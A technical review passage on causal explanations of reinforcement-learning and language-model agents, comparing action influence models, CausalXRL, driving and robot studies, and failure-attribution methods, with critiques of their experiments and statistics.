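In *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025) showed about 200 people three clips each of a simulated car. For each clip, participants ranked seven explanations of the car's behaviour by how well they would help someone understand the car. Four came from the researchers' causal method, which can explain an action by the current situation, the rewards, the likely transitions or the values of future states. The other three came from older methods that rely on rules of thumb.

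People preferred the causal version of the explanation for each type of information that an older method used. One older explanation was that the car moved right because it was in the left lane. The causal version added that the car would have hit something in the left lane within two seconds and that the right lane was empty.

This result suggests that Madumal and colleagues chose a fairly weak competitor for the first StarCraft II experiment. The relevant-variable statements came from a method by Khan and colleagues, which ranked sixth out of seven in the driving study, well below an older method by Elizalde and colleagues. However, the driving study used a very different task and measured only preferences.

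In a second study of about 200 people, Nashed and colleagues told some participants that they were passengers and others that they could take over the driving. Of the four types of explanation, the two groups' ratings differed significantly only for those based on the values of future states. The action influence experiments did not vary participants' roles in a comparable way, except that participants in the collaborative scenario had to imagine helping the agent.

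None of these three groups compared its explanations with action influence models, though all three cite the original method. Nashed and colleagues object that the method needs a causal graph in advance, discrete actions, and variables with no outgoing arrows. The three groups' results cannot show which method is best, because the agents, questions and odds of guessing correctly all differed. The closest thing to a replication here is the adversarial part of the 90-person experiment, which was run by the same group as the first experiment.

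A direct comparison should include at least one agent that behaves badly. Someone with no explanations would soon notice that the faulty agent only ever builds supply depots and would predict another one, while someone who had read that it builds depots to have more soldiers might keep expecting it to train some.

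## Using the method in larger games and other domains

The StarCraft II explanations came from a graph with nine variables. Researchers have since applied causal graphs to other games and to problems outside games, but their graphs are hardly any larger. The table compares models from Madumal and colleagues (2019), Yu and colleagues (2023) and Zhang and colleagues (2026).

| Year | Domain | State variables | Actions |
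|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | StarCraft II | 9 | 4 |
| 2019 | BipedalWalker | 14 | 4 motors |
| 2023 | Build-Marine | 6 | 5 |
| 2023 | LunarLander, continuous | 7 | 2 throttles |
| 2026 | PongDuel | 12 | Not on the arrows |
| 2026 | MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | Not on the arrows |

The largest model of 2026 has no more variables than the one for BipedalWalker in 2019, where the equations predicted the agent's actions poorly.

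Nine variables have 72 possible arrows between them, 14 variables have 182, and 300 variables, the scale of StarCraft II's full interface, have 89,700. If the test for each arrow has a 5% false positive rate, 300 unconnected variables would still produce about 4,500 arrows.

The number of tests can grow faster still. PC, a standard causal discovery algorithm, starts with every pair of variables connected and removes a connection if it finds that the two variables are independent given some set of the others. Zhang and colleagues put the worst case for such algorithms at about n^(k+2), where n is the number of variables and k is the largest number of neighbours of any variable. With k = 4, that is 7.5 million for 14 variables and a trillion for 100. Yu and colleagues' method tests each possible arrow only once, so its number of tests grows with the square of n. Zhang and colleagues are therefore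 wrong to apply the same objection to it.

Larger graphs also have longer chains, which are more likely to contain a mistake. If every arrow has an independent 95% chance of being right, all the arrows are right in 86% of three-arrow chains but only 60% of ten-arrow chains. Long chains are also harder to read. Even with seven variables, Yu and colleagues included only two kinds of reward in their LunarLander example, because the full chain was too complicated. Keeping only the two ends of a chain would shorten it, but the listener would have to work out the steps in between, and a longer chain has more of them.

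### Reducing a game to a few quantities

The 6,912 numbers that describe a MicroRTS board would allow about 48 million arrows between them. The main difficulty, though, is that each number describes a square of the board rather than a unit. When a soldier moves one square, it disappears from one set of variables and appears in another, so an arrow between two squares would hold only while the right units stood on them.

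The unit counts that Zhang and colleagues used avoid this problem. A person can understand an arrow from barracks to soldiers, and it means the same thing wherever the units are. But the counts leave out positions. An army beside the enemy's base and an identical army at home give the same counts, so no explanation can include the fact that the enemy was close.

A neural network could choose the variables instead, but the variables it chooses may not match what the actions change. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) tested this in simulated systems with 10 or 20 quantities. A planner used a causal model to predict the consequences of each action and reject unsafe actions. One version of the model used the observed quantities as its variables, and the other learned its own. The table gives the planner's safety violations on a scale where 0 matches a planner that uses the true equations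 and 1 matches a planner that predicts no change.

| Variables in the model | 10 quantities | 20 quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Observed quantities | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Learned by the network | 0.68 | 0.90 |

The learned variables did badly mainly because the model applied an action on the third quantity, for example, to the third learned variable, although nothing in the training made the two correspond. When the planner applied the action to the predicted observations instead, the score for 10 quantities improved from 0.68 to 0.34.

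Using the observed quantities, the software recovered the graph perfectly in all 15 runs with 10 variables. With 20 variables, it missed two to four of the 56 or 66 arrows and added no false ones. This is encouraging for larger graphs, but the training data were unusually informative because the simulation set a randomly chosen variable to a random value on about half of the steps. A trained agent would not do this.

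*Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* instead presents a method that learns a small high-level model from random changes to the agent's actions. The researchers applied the method to pendulum balancing and robot table tennis, but it does not explain individual actions.

### CausalXRL: counts instead of labelled arrows

In MicroRTS, workers gather resources, bases produce workers, and barracks produce light, heavy and ranged soldiers. Each player gives orders to all its units at once. If 10 units could each receive any of six orders, including "do nothing", a single step would have about 60 million possible combinations. The opponent's units act at the same time. Several orders from both sides may contribute to an enemy soldier's death, so Zhang and colleagues argue that labelling the arrow with one action makes no sense.

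Their method, CausalXRL, leaves the actions out of its strategic graphs and estimates how each count affects the others:

1. Record the counts from many matches, keeping only the steps at which some count changes.
2. For each ordered pair of variables, train a model to predict the change in the second from the first and the remaining counts.
3. Give the model a higher and a lower value of the first variable, with the remaining counts unchanged. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect.
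4. Collect many such estimates, and draw an arrow if the middle 95% of them are all positive or all negative.

The models are Bayesian additive regression trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees and measure how uncertain the total is. Suppose the software has 1,000 estimates of the effect of barracks on ranged soldiers. It ignores the 25 lowest and the 25 highest. It draws the arrow if 10 estimates are negative, because it ignores all 10, but not if 40 are negative, because 15 of them remain.

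An effect that is positive in some situations and negative in others may therefore get no arrow. To address this, the paper suggests grouping similar situations and drawing an arrow if any group has a consistent effect.

The global graph summarises all the matches. A local graph applies the same models to one moment in a match and labels each arrow with a number for the strength of the effect. Unlike the original action influence graph, both graphs can contain loops, because every arrow runs from a present count to a later change.

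In the main example, the agent plays blue and is building a barracks while red produces a heavy soldier. In the local graph, a blue barracks leads to blue ranged soldiers, which lead to fewer red heavy soldiers. The graph also links more blue heavy soldiers to fewer blue ranged soldiers, and vice versa, which the researchers interpret as a choice between two ways of spending resources. A few steps later, a ranged soldier from the new barracks killed a red heavy soldier. The researchers then simulated building more heavy soldiers instead, and one of those also killed a red heavy soldier. Both results agree with the graph, but they are weak evidence that its arrows are right, because soldiers of any type can kill enemies.

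### Rules that the graph leaves out

In the paper's own check of the 95% threshold, raising it from 90% to 95% removed five arrows, including two that should have stayed under the rules of the game. One ran from blue bases to blue workers, which come from bases, and the other from red barracks to red heavy soldiers, which come from barracks. A likely reason, at least for the first, is that each side has one base for most of a match, so the number of bases varies too little for the method to detect its effect. Raising the threshold to 99% also removed the loop between blue heavy and ranged soldiers used in the main example.

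The method can also draw false arrows. It assumes no hidden confounders, which Zhang and colleagues justify by stating that the recorded variables include everything relevant. But unit counts omit positions and health. If the agent builds ranged soldiers whenever the enemy comes close, and the enemy then kills some workers, the number of ranged soldiers would predict the loss of workers, although the enemy's approach caused both. The researchers added the time step to the models, which removes some false connections of this sort but not this one.

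The models also leave out a relevant count that the software has recorded. To predict the change in the number of red heavy soldiers, a model uses every count except the current number of red heavy soldiers. That number matters because red cannot lose soldiers it does not have. If blue builds ranged soldiers in response to red's heavy ones, blue will have more ranged soldiers when red has heavy soldiers to lose. The model could then overestimate how many of those losses the ranged soldiers caused.

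The paper describes a procedure for choosing the variables in which experts propose them independently, argue about disagreements while looking at the same recorded play, and then vote, with each vote weighted by the expert's confidence. If two experts with confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 accept a variable and one with 0.6 rejects it, its score is 1.4 / 2.0 = 0.7. In such a discussion, experts might well have noticed that minerals were missing from the StarCraft II graph. The paper does not compare the resulting variables with those a single researcher would choose.

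### How well it predicts behaviour

Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 episodes from trained agents in each of four environments. They added the agent's action to the graph as an ordinary variable and predicted it from its direct causes.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | Time for PC | Time for CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 s | 0.1 s |
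| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 s | 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 s | 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 s | 0.5 s |

The decision tree did better on CartPole, and CausalXRL did better on the other three, with its largest lead in MicroRTS-Lite. This lead does not show that the causal graph helped, because CausalXRL combines many trees, and such combinations usually predict better than a single tree. The comparison did not include a control for this, which would be the same combination of trees with every variable as an input and no graph.

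The test also covered only situations in which the local graph had at least one arrow into the action. When the method found no cause for the agent's action, it made no prediction that could be wrong. The paper does not report how many situations this excluded.

The speed advantage matters little at this size, because the software learns the graph only once and 21 seconds is a short wait. FCI, a relative of PC that allows for hidden common causes, took only 7.4 seconds on MicroRTS-Lite. The researchers list handling hundreds of variables as an unsolved problem.

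The CausalXRL paper does not compare its method with action influence models, on the grounds that the two explain different things. That is a good reason in MicroRTS, where many units act at once. But in CartPole and LunarLander the agent takes one action at a time, and action influence models had already produced predictions for both, so running the two methods on the same agents would have been straightforward.

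### Eight expert players

The researchers called their study with people exploratory. They recruited eight players with at least seven years' experience of strategy games. Each player watched a match and wrote down the causal connections they noticed, then compared their list with the global graph.

The experts then answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. With CausalXRL, they saw the current position and its local graph. In the control condition, they saw SHAP values, a common measure of how much each feature contributes to a prediction, and could look back at earlier positions. Every expert worked under both conditions, with different questions. They answered eight out of eight questions correctly with the local graphs and four out of eight in the control condition.

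If each expert answered one question under each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. A result this one-sided, in either direction, would happen by chance one time in eight. The answers to some questions were also close to what the graph displayed. For example, one question was which of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy soldiers, and an expert could look for the strongest arrow from enemy heavy soldiers. As with distal explanations, the materials may have given away some of the answers.

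On a five-point scale, the experts rated the local graphs 4.63 for helping them understand and 4.38 for including enough information. They rated the global graph 4.50 and 3.75. One expert wanted the global graph to show the direction of effects, because its arrows do not indicate whether the number of units rises or falls. The loop between heavy and ranged soldiers also confused this expert until the experimenter explained it. Beginners would probably struggle with a graph of 14 variables, since an expert needed help with a loop of two.

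### What labelled arrows provide

CausalXRL's unit-count graphs have no starting action or final reward, so a user cannot read the answer to "why did you build a barracks?" directly from them. They contain a path from barracks to ranged soldiers to fewer enemies, but the user has to pick it out from the other paths. The graphs also don't show the later action that a distal explanation would include.

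Without labels, the arrows mix the rules of the game with the habits of both players. In MicroRTS, heavy and ranged soldiers each take two resources to build, so building one leaves less for the other. But the agent's policy determines how it divides its resources, and no rule makes heavy soldiers reduce the number of ranged ones. Including the players' habits in the arrows gives useful information about the agent but makes "what if" answers less reliable. If the agent began to build far more heavy soldiers, the opponent might respond differently, and arrows fitted to the old matches might no longer hold.

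Many of the labels would be easy to restore. The rules of the game determine most of them, because a unit's abilities are fixed in advance, which Zhang and colleagues complain about. "Produce" belongs on the arrow from barracks to ranged soldiers, and "attack" on the arrow from ranged soldiers to enemy heavy ones. Labelling arrows with types of order instead of individual orders would avoid the 60 million combinations. The software could then explain that the agent built a barracks to produce ranged soldiers, which will attack the enemy's heavy ones.

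*WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a proposal for robots, generates a separate graph of the objects in the scene for each action under consideration. If a gripper pushes a red block into a blue one, arrows run from the gripper to the red block and from the red block to the blue one. If the gripper lifts the red block instead, the second arrow may disappear. The model uses the same functions for all objects of a given type, so adding a block requires more calculation but no new equations. In a strategy game, one function for ranged soldiers attacking heavy ones could likewise cover armies of any size.

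Yang and colleagues also prove that ordinary records are not enough to determine what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose a robot can push or grasp a block, and each action works half the time. In one factory, both actions fail on half the blocks and work on the other half. In another, exactly one of the two actions works on each block. The robot tries only one action on each block, so the records from the two factories look identical. Yet after a failed push, grasping would never have worked in the first factory and would always have worked in the second.

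This limit applies to any "why not" answer about a single event whose result depends on chance or hidden properties. Their model handles it by assuming that the weight, friction and random disturbances inferred from the actual attempt would be the same in the imagined one. A simulator that can return to the same moment allows a direct check. The paper describes experiments of this kind but reports no results.

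### Cars and mobile networks

*Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles* (Howard, Hawes and Kunze, 2025) explains the behaviour of vehicles in recordings of real traffic. The nodes of its graph are actions, and an arrow means one driver's action caused another's. An explanation might be that the green car slowed down because the red car overtook and the green car's driver wanted to stay safe.

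The drivers' goals are unknown, so the software infers them. It simulates the other actions a driver could have taken, then weights several possible aims, such as speed, distance from the car in front and avoiding collisions, so that the chosen action scores best. It then plans the driver's action twice, once in the recorded situation and once in a simulation where the other car did not act. If the two plans differ enough, the software draws an arrow. Its equations for the vehicles' motion come from physics, so it doesn't have to learn them from limited data.

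They tested the method on 115 highway scenes, each with two nearby cars in one lane and other cars that should have had no influence on them. It found 83.5% of the true connections, and its best F1 score, which combines this figure with precision, was 0.768. If both figures come from the same setting, about 71% of the connections it reported were real. One version of the group's earlier method had a higher F1 score but could not include the drivers' aims in its explanations.

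In one scene, the software correctly detected that two cars were probably affecting each other, but only because its simulated driver veered off the road in a different way in each of the two plans. None of the aims included staying in the lane. This would count as a success under a score based only on which cars are connected, although the explanation would be nonsense.

Islam, Barua and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden applied a similar approach to an agent that controls a simulated wireless network, in *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals* (2026). Their software learns a causal model of the network and the reward, then uses causal chains and counterfactuals to explain why one action leads to more reward than another. They report that the model closely approximates the simulator, with minimal loss in the agent's performance. Explaining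 a finished agent cannot make it perform worse, so the reported loss suggests that they also used the causal model in training or control.

The experiment in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* was much smaller, with four variables in CartPole and eight in LunarLander. Its importance scores were highest for the pole's angle in CartPole and for horizontal position in LunarLander, which makes physical sense. The learned model's predictions of the next state had an average correlation of 0.997 with the true values, but predicting no change at all might do almost as well, because a step in these games lasts a fiftieth of a second and most variables barely change in that time. The experiment compared the importance scores only with random scores and involved no human participants.

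### Language-model agents

Researchers have also applied causal explanation to agents built on language models, which carry out tasks in steps such as searching, writing code and running other programs. Most of the work from 2026 is about finding which step made a run fail. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of systems in which several such agents work together, describes AgentTrace, a method that recovers a causal graph from the log of a run. The graph's arrows represent the order of steps, messages between agents and the passing of data.

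*CausalFlow* (2026) tests a step by replacing it and rerunning all later steps. A language model proposes several small corrections, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns failure into success. A harmless step can count as responsible under this rule, because language models often behave differently each time they run. If repeating the rest of the task would succeed 20% of the time anyway, five useless corrections would produce at least one success 67% of the time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step and measures the shift in the whole distribution of outcomes, which better separates the step's effect from luck. Its developers checked it on artificial cases with known causes.

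*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) defines the root cause of a failed run as the earliest step whose correction would have led to success. This definition fails when a run contains two unrelated mistakes, each bad enough to ruin it. Correcting either one leaves the other in place, so neither counts as the root cause.

Users can also ask what would have happened if they had given a different instruction. To answer this, *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) uses a structural causal model of four variables: the prompt, the agent's actions, the environment's response and the final report. The software changes the prompt and generates new actions that stay close to the originals when the change is small. The equation for the actions is the language model itself, so this part of the explanation cannot misrepresent the agent the way a surrogate tree can. The environment's response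 must still come from a separate model.

These methods explain a single run, whereas an action influence model describes an environment that the agent acts in repeatedly. Some software agents work in such environments. Madapathi gives the example of an agent that changes a database and silently removes a rule that other programs depend on. The paper suggests database fields, configuration values and measures of a service's health as variables. An arrow labelled "remove rule" could then lead to invalid records and then to failed requests, which would answer "why not remove the rule?" The paper's experiments used only synthetic systems, with no language models.
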